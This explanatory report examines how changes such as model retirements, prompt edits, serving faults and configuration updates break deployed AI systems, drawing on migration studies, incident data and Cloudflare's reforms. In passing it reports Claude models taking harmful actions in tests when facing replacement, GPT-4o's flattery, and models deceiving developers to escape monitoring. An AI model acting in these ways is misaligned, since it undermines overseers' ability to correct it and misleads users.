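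To check the automatic matching, two people independently read a sample of 300 matched commits. They agreed that only 62% were genuine moves away from the retired model. Most of the others updated a list of models or documentation, moved a project to the retired model, or had nothing to do with its retirement. False matches were more common before the shutdown dates, so correcting for them raised the estimated share of changes made after shutdown from 72% to 82% (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%).

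Projects typically made the change 39 days after shutdown. Of the changes made after shutdown, only 9% came within a week and 55% within three months. Popular projects did not make the change any earlier than obscure ones. The 85 projects that went through two or more retirements were late 73% of the time, both at the first retirement and at later ones, although they reacted faster after the later shutdowns.

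The coders classed 40% of the genuine changes made after shutdown as repairs to a live system, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% as tidying up lists of models. These labels don't support the conclusion that four in five applications broke, or the description in Kim's abstract of the late changes as coming "after the application had started failing". Multiplying 82% by 40% suggests that about a third of all the migrations were late repairs. The true share could be higher, because developers do not always describe the fault they are fixing. It could also be lower, because one of the search terms was "model_not_found", an error message that developers mostly see once a model has gone.

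Public code may also be a poor guide to commercial systems. GitHub contains many hobby projects and abandoned experiments whose owners have little reason to act before a deadline, while a company with paying customers may have staff who watch for such notices. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful replacement at Verint, a software company whose question-answering service handles 5.3 million interactions a month. The team calibrated automatic scores with a small number of human judgements, then compared candidate models on correctness, refusals and style, but nobody has measured how many companies do this.

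### Does longer notice help?

Kim found that migrations were less often late when providers gave more notice. After correction, 89% of migrations away from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI's. OpenAI gave a full year's notice for its Assistants API, a set of tools for building assistants, and only 13% of those migrations were late. In a statistical model, the odds of a late migration fell by about three quarters with each 2.7-fold increase in notice. For example, if 90% of developers are late with 60 days' notice, the model predicts that about 70% will be late with 163 days' notice.

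This result depends heavily on the Assistants API. For five OpenAI retirements announced about six to eight months ahead, 59% to 97% of the changes were still late, which overlaps with the 79% to 98% for Anthropic retirements announced two to four months ahead. Leaving the Assistants API also meant rewriting code, not just changing a model's name, and this may have prompted developers to start early whatever the notice. Longer notice probably helps, but six months is not enough on its own to prevent late changes.

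Even a long notice doesn't help developers who miss the email. Kim found several projects whose developers learned of a model's retirement only when requests began to fail. OpenAI now includes a shutdown date in the model information that programs can request, so a deployer's software could check the date every night.

### How applications fail, and how much work the repair takes

In the simplest failures, the provider's server returns an error and the feature stops working. About 8% of the genuine migrations (14 of 180) involved a *silent failure*, in which the application hid the error. Developers often write code that catches errors so users never see a technical message. In these 14 migrations, that code returned an empty result, an apology or a made-up default. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Silent failures are probably under-counted, because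 a developer has to notice one before fixing it.

Changing the model's name does not always restore the service, because some newer models reject settings that older ones accepted. Since October 2026, for instance, the latest version of Anthropic's API has returned an error if a request sets the temperature.

The amount of new code depended on the type of application, which Kim estimated from the code its developers had changed.

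| Type of application | Number of migrations | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts and reads replies | 3,056 | 6 |
| Uses tools or agents | 506 | 63 |
| Searches documents to answer questions | 307 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 62 | 693 |

Fine-tuned applications needed the most work, measured in lines of code, because a new base model makes the old fine-tuning useless. This result comes from only 62 cases, and in the hand-checked sample the three more complex types had medians of 224 to 411 lines. Lines of code also don't measure the time developers spend on testing, rewriting prompts and preparing new training data.

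Few projects seem to have done much testing. Only 4.5% of the commit descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, and most developers just replaced one model name with another. Some may have tested by hand without recording it. Without any tests, developers who made a six-line change would not know whether the new model had a negative flip rate of 5% or 48%.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

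On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. An employee mentioned the plan in passing during the launch broadcast, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI backtracks on plan to mothball old AI models after user outcry*. OpenAI gave no notice period, and existing conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). Developers who used GPT-4o through the API kept their access.

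Users objected at once to the removal of GPT-4o. Sam Altman said the next day that OpenAI would restore it for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could select it again. He promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post in which he wrote that suddenly removing models people relied on in their work had been a mistake.

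*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a language model to sort 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. About 22,900 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and some gave two. The most common reasons were trust or an emotional bond (37%), the model's style and the quality of its answers (31%), users' rights (29%) and the lack of an equivalent replacement (28%). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts, found signs of emotional attachment in 27%. Other users described the time they had spent learning the model's quirks and building workflows around its answers.

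These posts came from committed protesters. Wu counted only 6,270 accounts, averaging about ten posts each, when some 700 million people used ChatGPT every week. Nobody has published a flip rate for the creative and personal tasks the protesters cared about, so it is unclear how often GPT-5 did those tasks worse rather than just differently.

OpenAI may have wanted to change some of what users missed. It had already rolled back a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, and it admitted before the GPT-5 launch that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Any count of negative flips depends on the measure chosen, since a more cautious reply to a distressed user is an improvement in safety but a loss in warmth.

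OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and fifteen days is hard to reconcile with "plenty of notice". The company said it was doing so because newer models now offered more warmth and more control over style, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage understates demand if it counts all ChatGPT users, because free users could not choose the model. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), a machine-written summary, attributes the retirement to eight lawsuits over suicides and mental health crises, but OpenAI did not give the lawsuits as a reason.

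### Reasons to retire a model and reasons to keep it

Providers retire older models mainly to free machines and staff for newer ones. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of running models for the public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Even a model with few users needs machines ready to answer them, and engineers must keep it working as the serving software changes. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* to developers about its 2026 shutdowns also mentions reliability and a simpler choice of models as reasons.

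Safety is a stronger reason, but it applies to fewer retirements. If an old model has a serious flaw that its provider cannot repair, every extra month of access exposes more people to the flaw. Microsoft and OpenAI both reserve the right to give shorter notice in such cases.

Deployers want to keep a model because they know how it behaves. They have tested it, fitted their prompts and software to it, and sometimes trained their own version. Each replacement can undo that work, even if the new model is better on average. Anthropic acknowledges that retirements disadvantage users who value a particular model and researchers who need old models for comparison. It also says that some Claude models have taken harmful actions in tests with fictional scenarios when they faced replacement and had no other way to object.

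Much of the disagreement is about who pays. A provider pays for the machines that run an old model, while thousands of customers pay to move to a new one. Kim argues that longer notice would cost providers little, because only 8% of the projects switched to another provider after a retirement. But this also means that providers lose few customers by giving short notice, so they have little commercial reason to extend it.

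A published policy gives deployers only limited protection. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the API on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice, but on the same page it promises six months for generally available models, and neither model appears to be a preview or a specialised variant. It cites no safety or compliance concern there that would explain the shorter notice.

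Replacement is hardest for deployers with fine-tuned versions, because those versions shut down with the base model. OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning. From 6 January 2027, eight days before GPT-4o shuts down, the last eligible customers can no longer start new training.

Developers can compromise between keeping a model available to everyone and switching it off. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This means it could bring a retired model back later, but it doesn't help an application that needs the model now. Anthropic has also kept one retired model, Claude Opus 3, available to some users. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity so that a customer can keep using a model after its shutdown date. Customers have to arrange this with the sales team, so it is more likely to suit a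 large company than a small one.

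## How large the problem is, and whether it is neglected

The AI incidents described so far are known only because a company chose to explain them or outsiders noticed them. They show how changes break AI systems, but not what share of all failures comes from changes. Estimating that share requires records of all kinds of failures, and the most detailed published analyses of such records cover Microsoft.

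### Microsoft's incident records

Chen and colleagues studied incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in Microsoft's generative AI services, including Azure OpenAI, through which companies use OpenAI's models. Their general statistics cover hundreds of thousands of incidents, but they looked for causes only in severe incidents that had a detailed analysis on file, and they assigned each of those a single root cause.

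| Root cause | Share | Did a change cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as worn-out chips and network faults | 27.2% | Mostly not |
| Configuration: an update conflicts with something else | 6.4% | Yes |
| Configuration: a wrong value | 13.1% | Only if someone set it after launch |
| Configuration: a missing value or too tight a limit | 5.0% | Sometimes |
| Code bugs | 21.5% | Only if the bug arrived with an update |
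| Incorrect use by customers | 14.1% | Rarely |
| Operation errors | 12.7% | Often |

Only the configuration updates are changes by definition. The code bug category does not separate bugs present since the first release from those introduced by a later update. Operation errors include both changes, such as installing an outdated component, and failures to make a needed change, such as letting a password expire.

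Counting every configuration issue, code bug and operation error as change-induced gives a rough upper limit of 59% of incidents. How engineers fixed the incidents is a better guide to the lower limit than what caused them. They ended 15.2% of the incidents by rolling back a deployment or a configuration, which usually means they had traced the problem to a change. They may have fixed some of the faulty configuration updates in other ways, and adding all of those would raise the lower limit to 21.6%. The true share is therefore probably between 15% and 59%. It would be about 33% if changes caused half of the doubtful cases, but that half is a guess.

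The upper end is probably too high. In 35.7% of the incidents, the symptom was a failed deployment, such as a customer's fine-tuned model that did not come online in time. Someone was making a change in these cases, but the failure often did not break anything that already worked.

The sample also limits what the range can show, because it comes from one company and covers severe incidents with thorough written analyses, which may differ from ordinary ones. Microsoft built its incident system to track faults in its services, so only 14.5% of the incidents appeared as invalid output, meaning poor answers or a malfunctioning content filter. The kitchen-appliance shop's mistaken refusal to take back a toaster would probably never enter such a system, because the service was running normally and the faulty prompt belonged to a customer of the service.

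A second Microsoft study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), gives a lower figure. It covers all 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 in a service that runs language models and some other AI models. Failures of the inference engine, the program that loads a model and computes its replies, made up 60% of the incidents, and most of these were timeouts or exhausted resources. Another 20% were infrastructure failures, 16% were model configuration failures and 4% were operational failures.

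The incidents most likely to involve a change are the 25 model configuration failures, another eight or so caused by misconfigured deployment templates, and two that occurred during rollouts. Together they make up 22% of the total. But some of the wrong settings may date from the original installation, and some of the timeouts may have followed a change nobody connected with them. Incidents with several causes were classified by the cause that appeared first in the written summary.

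Both studies sort failures mainly by the part that failed, not by what triggered the failure. When an engine runs out of memory, that counts as an engine failure whether the trigger was a surge in traffic or a new setting that doubled the length of replies.

Google's older research has the same limitation. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examined outages in one of the company's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines and found that most had less to do with machine learning than with the difficulty of running one system across many computers. *Demystifying ML in Production*, a talk by another Google engineer, McGlohon, gives the figures as 30% "inherent to ML" and 40% "inherent to distributed systems". McGlohon lists badly validated rollouts among the usual problems but doesn't say how many outages they caused. The pipeline also predates today's chatbots, so its history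 mainly shows that an AI system can fail for ordinary reasons.

### What public databases record

Public collections cover more companies but contain less about causes. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) presents a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026. About 95% of the providers' status reports give no cause. Deployment or configuration changes account for 20% of those that do. That fits the Microsoft figures, but the few outages that providers explain are unlikely to be a random sample.

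*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) covers 705 failures reported by users of open-source language models. The main difficulties were with the computing environment, configuration and deployment rather than flaws in the models. All three kinds of problem can arise when someone first installs a model, so this finding does not measure how often changes to working systems cause failures.

The AI Incident Database, a large public collection of harms and near misses, contained 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). One of its classification schemes covers technical causes such as insufficient training data and concept drift, in which the patterns a model learned stop holding. But Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that nobody has applied any of the database's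 schemes to all of its incidents. The database therefore cannot be used to calculate what share of its incidents were caused by updates.

Classifying every incident would not solve the problem, because the necessary facts are often missing. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the database draws on news articles and lacks activity logs and details of the systems involved. A journalist can report that a chatbot insulted a customer without learning that someone had edited its prompt the night before.

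*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events involving AI agents. In 92 of them, an agent failed although nobody was attacking it, and 87 of these failures did real harm. The registry sorts triggers into eight families, including malicious instructions, misuse and conventional security holes, but has none for updates. It also applies a security checklist that has a code for an update someone has tampered with, but no separate code for a legitimate update that goes wrong. This emphasis on security may reflect the registry's purpose, which is to improve security tests. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, and they warn that their counts cannot be used to calculate failure rates.

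Official reporting forms could fill the gap but do not yet. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies keep a time-stamped log of model updates, fine-tuning, and changes to safety layers and to the tools a system can use. Yet their proposed incident form has fields only for the model's version and release date, and it does not list a recent change among its suggested contributing factors. Adding a question about what changed in the month before the incident would help. The answers would still need to be compared with ordinary months, because a system that changes every other day will have changed recently whether or not a change caused the incident.

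### The argument for neglect

The case that change-induced failures in AI are both common and neglected has five steps:

1. Changes cause a large share of the failures of mature systems.
2. People change deployed AI systems often, and several organisations can change the same system.
3. The effects of a change are harder to foresee in an AI system than in ordinary software.
4. Changes therefore cause a large share of AI failures.
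5. Research and evaluation deal mainly with models at the time of their release.

If all five are true, an important source of failure receives too little attention.

**Mature systems.** The evidence suggests only that changes cause many of the failures in some mature systems, especially software that its owners revise constantly, which is a weaker claim than the argument requires. Google attributed 68% of its outages to new versions and configurations, but British financial firms attributed only 7% to 24% of theirs to changes, depending on which incidents were included. The shares for maintenance in aviation vary just as widely. It is also unclear whether AI services count as mature, since 45.9% of the generative AI services in the data that Chen and colleagues used were still in development or preview.

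Several parties can change a deployed AI system. The provider can alter the weights and serving software, and the deployer can alter the prompt, the harness and the data files. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that a provider's new model version is not a change event within the deployer's organisation, so the deployer's usual change control does not catch it. It is harder to establish how often these changes happen. Chauvin and colleagues detected fewer than one sudden shift per endpoint per year, although their method missed small ones. Prompts and harnesses probably change much more often, but the published change histories come from a few companies.

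**The effects of a change can be hard to foresee.** Anthropic tested its word limit for weeks without discovering that it made the models write worse code, and OpenAI's tests did not detect the flattery in GPT-4o. Automatic checks can also miss faults in AI output. In the Microsoft data, people reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents before a monitor did, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. In a conference talk about an outage, Underwood (2021), who then led reliability work on machine learning at Google, said that many incidents are "detected first in public" because the quality of a model's output is hard to monitor.

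*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives an example of why such faults are hard to notice. Wu, who is not the Wu who compiled the outage registry, runs a personal assistant built on language models. An error page from a website got into the material for the assistant's daily digest. The model treated it as news and wrote a plausible analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A conventional program would more likely have crashed or printed the error.

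People first noticed about 70% of the 22 failures in that study by reading the assistant's output, although the system had 4,286 automatic tests. That percentage is less surprising because the study included only failures that had escaped the checks for a while. The largest group, with eight failures, included skipped deployment steps, a familiar kind of maintenance error.

None of this directly compares AI with ordinary software. Microsoft's monitoring of its AI services was less developed, with about 26 distinct monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported, against 74 for other services. Better monitoring could narrow the gap in detection, and in the later Microsoft study automatic systems caught 74% of incidents. People may also be slow to notice a fault they could have predicted, and ordinary changes can surprise engineers too, as the Cloudflare outage showed. For a proper comparison,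 engineers would predict which test results each change would make worse, for both kinds of system, and researchers would then count the surprises.

**The share of AI failures.** This step does not follow from the previous three, because the share also depends on failures from other causes, and AI services have many such causes. Suppose an ordinary service has ten outages a month, seven of them (70%) from changes. An AI service might have twice as many from changes, 14, plus 28 from overload and broken chips. Changes would then cause only a third of its outages.

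The answer also depends on what counts as one failure. Suppose the shop's assistant gives a wrong answer in 25 of its 500 daily conversations whatever version it runs, and an update adds two more. The update causes 2 of the 27 wrong answers, or 7%. But the shop does not open an incident for every routine mistake, so the update may be the only entry in its incident log, which would make the share 100%.

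The direct evidence is therefore a better guide than the argument. It suggests that changes cause at least about 15% of severe incidents in AI services, and possibly more than half. That is a large share, though another cause may account for more. The estimate covers only service incidents, and no comparable figure exists for bad answers.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five leading AI companies and six American universities. It found that the companies' research increasingly concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before deployment. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes issues that arise when models are in use, such as persuasion, false statements, and medical and financial settings.

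These figures only partly support the claim. They do not separate research on updates from other research on deployed systems, and a language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts. Most of the studies of silent updates, negative flips and fine-tuning described earlier appeared after the period the figures cover. A new model version is also itself a release, so pre-release tests apply to model updates. Those tests are much less likely to cover a deployer's edit to a prompt or a provider's change to its serving software.

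### The engineers who already study changes

A count of research papers can miss the reliability engineers who work on this problem every day. They keep large computer services running, and controlling changes is a central part of their job. In *SRE for ML* (2021), Underwood says Google had been doing this kind of work on machine learning for more than ten years. In a talk, McGlohon advises engineers to validate every change to programs, settings and data before it goes live. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 study devoted entirely to incidents caused by changes in large online services.

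The leading AI companies have hired from this field. By March 2025 Underwood was in charge of reliability at Anthropic and, with Brendan Burns of Microsoft, led a conference session on rollouts, monitoring and related problems (Underwood and Burns, 2025, *Running ML in Production*). Five months later, three faults in Anthropic's serving software lowered the quality of Claude's answers. Those faults are evidence that the problem is hard even for a company that was already working on it.

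This objection shows that some people do study the problem, but much of the engineers' experience concerns whether a service responds, and how fast, rather than whether its answers are good. In the talk, Underwood asked who should handle problems with a model's quality, and called the question "unsolved". The developers understand what the model is supposed to do, but once a model is stable, the cause is often a systems issue such as a stalled pipeline or a wrong serving setting. Handling a drop in quality after a routine change therefore takes knowledge of both the model and the systems that run it, and each team can easily assume that the other is watching for such drops.

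The advice also comes mostly from large companies with specialised staff. A company with three engineers may have nobody whose job is to compare the assistant's answers before and after an edit. Such companies may lack the time and people to apply the research more than they lack the research itself.

### Frequent failures and grave ones

How often a type of failure happens is a poor measure of how much it matters. Suppose changes to AI systems cause 300 failures a year that each cost £20,000, for a total of £6 million. A disaster that would cost £100 billion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year has an expected cost of £100 million a year. On these invented figures, research on the disaster deserves priority even if no such disaster ever appears in an incident database.

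Lawmakers make a similar distinction. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. California's law on advanced models covers loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. An hour of slow chatbot replies would rarely qualify under either law, and slow or failing services make up much of the Microsoft data.

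This is a good reason not to set priorities by counting outages, but a disaster can also begin with a change. A mechanic's switch setting contributed to 121 deaths on the Helios flight. In AI, fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and an edit to a content filter or an agent's permissions could remove the last barrier to serious harm. If such changes accounted for a fifth of the risk of the £100 billion disaster, that share alone would have an expected cost of £20 million a year, more than three times that of the 300 ordinary failures. The real share is unknown, and there have been too few AI disasters to estimate it from experience.

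### Changes that reveal what was already there

Some failures that appear to come from updates may really come from the model. Fine-tuning, for example, seems to weaken refusals by exposing a tendency to comply that the model already had. Similarly, a better-trained model than Grok might have stayed civil when given the old instructions that were revived in July 2025.

If a harmful tendency is in the weights, preventing one bad edit may only delay the failure, because another edit, an unusual request or a determined attacker can bring it out later. A company with perfect change control could still have a dangerous model, whereas better training would remove the tendency from every product built on that model. On this view, counting updates shows when a problem came to light and distracts from its source.

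The objection is strong for lost refusals and some prompt edits, but it does not fit many other cases. The error that deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning did not reveal a hidden tendency in the model. Neither did the wrong chip setting that put Thai characters into English answers, nor the failure of applications when a provider switched off their model. OpenAI attributes GPT-4o's flattery to new training that weakened something that had been limiting it, so that update changed the model's weights.

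A change can matter a great deal even when the model's tendency is old. The shop's model tends to invent tracking numbers, for example, and the new harness let them through. Developers also cannot train away tendencies they have not yet discovered. Until they can, the software around the model has to contain some of these tendencies, and it needs protection against careless edits.

### Models and the systems around them

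The dispute over neglect is part of a wider one about what safety work should examine. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes two traditions. Conventional safety engineers work on downstream safety, assessing a system in its context of use, such as a car on particular roads in particular weather. Research on the most advanced AI models more often concerns upstream safety, meaning properties that do not depend on one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

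In the essay *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most safety questions can't be answered without context. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that lure people to a harmful web page. The email may look like any message about a deadline, and the model never sees the page, so it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing ordinary ones too. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, for example in email scanners.

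The same reasoning applies to changes. An assistant that reads a returns policy cannot tell from the text alone that the shop replaced it yesterday. If safety depends on the whole combination of model, prompt, tools and data, a test result applies only to the combination tested, and any edit can make that result out of date. But the essay is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies "less strongly" to many other failures, and they do not claim that testing or training models is useless. Their essay therefore supports more research on deployed systems, but it is not evidence about how often changes cause harm.

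A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its context, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful regardless of how they are used.

The case for concentrating on models rests largely on scale. If 10,000 companies build on one model, a repair to its weights can protect all of them, including those that would never have found the flaw. Only someone with access to the weights can make that repair, and for a hosted model that usually means the provider. A tendency to deceive or to resist control would also be present in every product built on the model, so it makes sense to look for it before release. But the repair reaches companies as a new model version, and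 some of their applications will then fail at tasks they used to handle correctly. The provider cannot test for this without knowing how each company uses the model.

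## Testing, staged release and rollback

Since a provider cannot test a new model in every product that uses it, deployers need safeguards of their own. A simple formula shows what each kind of safeguard can achieve:

expected harm per year = changes per year × chance that a change is faulty × chance that checks miss the fault × days the fault stays live × harm per day

Suppose the kitchen-appliance shop changes its assistant 200 times a year and 2% of the changes, or four, are faulty. If each fault stays live for 14 days, the shop has 56 fault-days a year without checks. If checks before release catch 90% of the faults, an average of 0.4 a year get through, and the total falls to 5.6 fault-days. At £500 of harm per fault-day, the checks prevent about £25,000 of harm a year.

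With these figures, no fault gets through in about two years out of three. If the checks caught only 80% of faults, the shop would still have a 45% chance of a year with no missed faults, so one such year does not show how well the checks work.

The shop's figures are invented and may be too favourable. The British financial regulator found that 1.6% of firms' changes caused an incident, a rate that includes only faults that had got past the firms' checks. The equivalent rate for the shop is 0.2%. At the firms' rate, 200 changes would produce 3.2 live faults and about 45 fault-days.

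| Factor | Safeguards that reduce it |
|---|---|
| Changes per year | Keeping a fixed version |
| Chance that a change is faulty | Comments that explain old instructions, review by a second person |
| Chance that checks miss the fault | Regression tests, replays of recorded runs |
| Days the fault stays live | Monitoring, rollback |
| Harm per day | Staged release, limits on what an agent can delete or pay out |

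Halving any factor halves the harm, so raising the catch rate from 90% to 95% reduces harm as much as making half as many changes. In practice the factors affect one another. Tests catch obvious faults most easily, and users take longer to notice the subtle ones that remain, so the average number of days a fault stays live can rise as the tests improve.

### How large a regression test has to be

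A regression test runs the old and new versions on a set of tasks and checks whether anything has got worse. Suppose the old version succeeds on 80% of tasks and the new one on 77%. If each version gets its own random sample of tasks, the number needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. With 0.80 and 0.77, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.3371 / 0.0009, or about 2,900 tasks per version. A team that used 200 tasks per version would miss the drop about nine times in ten.

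Testing both versions on the same tasks can require far fewer tasks than testing each version on a separate set. Tasks that both versions pass or both fail cancel out in the comparison, so only the tasks on which they differ help show which is better. If d is the share of such tasks and p₁ and p₂ are the two versions' success rates, the number of tasks needed is roughly 7.85 × d / (p₁ − p₂)². If the new version newly fails 5% of tasks and newly passes 2%, d is 7% and about 610 tasks are enough. If it newly fails 13% and newly passes 10%, the drop is still three points, but d is 23% and the test needs about 2,000 tasks. If the two versions succeed and fail independently of each other, d is about 34% and using the same tasks saves nothing.

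Randomness in the answers pushes d up. Running each task several times reduces this noise, though it also takes more computing time.

Testing also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, a harmless change will look significantly worse about 2.5% of the time and significantly better equally often. The shop makes 196 harmless changes a year, so it can expect about five false alarms, more than its four real faults. If it runs ten separate tests on each change and investigates whenever one of them looks worse, it can expect about 44. Rerunning every flagged change on fresh tasks would cut false alarms from about five a year to about one every eight years. But a three-point drop would then have to show up twice, so the chance of catching it would fall from 80% to 64%.

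A bigger test doesn't help if none of its tasks trigger the fault. The Claude Code error appeared only after an hour's pause, so no number of short sessions would have revealed it.

### What a staged release can detect

In a staged release, a company gives a change to a small share of users first and extends it to more users only if no problems appear. This works well when a fault is frequent and obvious. If a new version crashes in every session, automatic monitoring can detect it within seconds, and only the first group of users is affected.

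Rare faults are much harder to find this way. Suppose a fault affects one session in 2,000 and one affected user in 50 reports it. A first stage of 10,000 sessions will contain about five affected sessions and produce an average of 0.1 reports. The company then has a 90% chance of receiving no reports and releasing the change to everyone. To have a 95% chance of at least one report, it needs 300,000 sessions, which would produce three reports on average. A service with 10 million sessions a day reaches that number in three days by giving the change to 1% of its traffic. The kitchen-appliance shop, with 500 conversations a day, would need more than a year and a half even if every customer had the new version.

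One report might not be enough either. If one session in 1,000 normally leads to a complaint, the first 10,000 sessions will produce about ten complaints unrelated to the change, and one more will not stand out.

A company can learn more from the same sessions by examining them instead of waiting for complaints. If a second model reads all 10,000 and recognises half of the affected ones, it has about a 92% chance of finding at least one. If it also wrongly flags one unaffected session in 200, a person will need an afternoon to read through about 50 false alarms and find the two or three real cases.

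A company also has to choose measures that can reveal the problem. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update relied partly on whether users liked the answers, so adding more users would not have corrected this flaw in the test.

### Cloudflare's reforms

Cloudflare was already releasing its software in stages before its outage of 18 November 2025. New versions went first to its employees and then to growing shares of customers, and the system reversed them automatically if a measurement looked wrong. Configuration changes skipped these stages and reached most of the network within seconds. Cloudflare valued this speed because it helped engineers respond to attacks. On 5 December 2025, engineers were protecting customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, when a change to a security tool triggered another outage. The outage interrupted 28% of the applications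 behind the network for about 25 minutes.

Cloudflare put the repair work ahead of all other projects, published a plan in December and reported in May that it had finished (Cloudflare, 2026). The most important reform was to treat configuration like software. A new internal system called Snapstone bundles a configuration change into a package, releases it gradually, monitors the network's health and rolls the package back if the network's health gets worse. Engineers can use it for a single setting or for a data file, such as the one that caused the November outage.

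Another reform changes what a machine does with bad input. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) explains that the company's systems will now use the last known good configuration where possible, which it calls "fail stale". If the bot-detection software receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the old one. If no old file is available, it lets traffic through without a proper bot check, since a website with weaker protection is better than one that doesn't load. For other products, Cloudflare decided case by case whether to let traffic through or block it.

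This would probably have prevented the November crash, but it works only when the machine can detect that the file is bad. The older software that gave every request a bot score of zero had accepted the file without an error, so only measuring the scores would have revealed the problem. Similarly, the shop's assistant could load a policy file with the wrong return period without an error. The shop could require a person to confirm any new file that changes the return period, or that changes a price by more than a set amount.

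An old configuration becomes less useful over time, so engineers need an alarm when a machine has been using an old bot file for too long.

Cloudflare also divided some services into separate copies for different groups of customers and now sends changes to free customers first. In one week in the spring of 2026, it started more than 50 releases of one such service, often with several in progress at once. Releasing to free customers first protects the most critical traffic but exposes those customers to faults before anyone else. The first stage also won't reveal faults in features that only paying customers use.

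During both outages, Cloudflare's own security systems kept engineers from reaching the tools they needed, so the company built backup access to 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 people. It also wrote a set of engineering rules, each with a link to the reasons for it. One rule bans the command that made the software crash in November. An AI reviewer now checks all code against the rules.

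Cloudflare says that a repeat of the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. That is plausible, but the claim covers only one known fault. The company has not published failure rates from before and after the reforms.

### When rollback fails

A fault stays live until someone notices it, finds the cause and reverses the change. Rollback shortens the last step, and sometimes the second, if engineers reverse recent changes before they know which one caused the fault. Suppose a fault lasts 14 days, with 12 days before anyone notices it, one and a half days of investigation and half a day of repair. An instant rollback would save only half a day unless the engineers tried it before they found the cause.

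Damage can also remain after a rollback, as Cloudflare found on 20 February 2026 when a change made as part of its reforms went wrong. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an attempt to automate the removal of customers' internet addresses, which staff had previously done by hand. A new task was meant to query a database for the blocks of addresses awaiting deletion. Because of a mistake in the query, the database returned every block, and the task started to delete them all.

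The task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, or a quarter, in the 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. At that rate it would have removed the rest in about two and a half hours more. Stopping the task prevented further losses but did not bring back the deleted records. Customers could restore many of the blocks themselves from a control panel. About 300 blocks had also lost the settings that linked them to Cloudflare's products, and engineers had to send those settings again to every machine in the network. Recovery took more than four hours after the task had stopped. (Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as 6 hours 7 minutes, but the times in their own log are 5 hours 7 minutes apart.)

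Cloudflare had tested the steps that a customer would follow, but not a task that changed customers' data on its own, and its test data was not realistic enough to reveal the mistake. It now plans to keep dated copies of its live settings so engineers can quickly restore a working set, and to add a *circuit breaker*, which stops any process that withdraws or deletes too much too fast. An AI agent could have a similar safeguard. The shop could suspend automatic refunds whenever the hourly total exceeds three times its usual level, without having to predict which fault might cause the rise.

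A deployer cannot roll back to a model that its provider has retired. If the deployer switches to a new model three months before the old one's shutdown date instead of one week before, it can roll back for three months instead of one week.

People may also have acted on the bad output already. A rollback does not alert a customer who received wrong gas hob instructions last Tuesday. Recording which version produced each answer helps staff find and contact the affected customers. If the shop also holds automatic refunds for 24 hours before paying them, it can cancel those that a faulty version approved in the past day.

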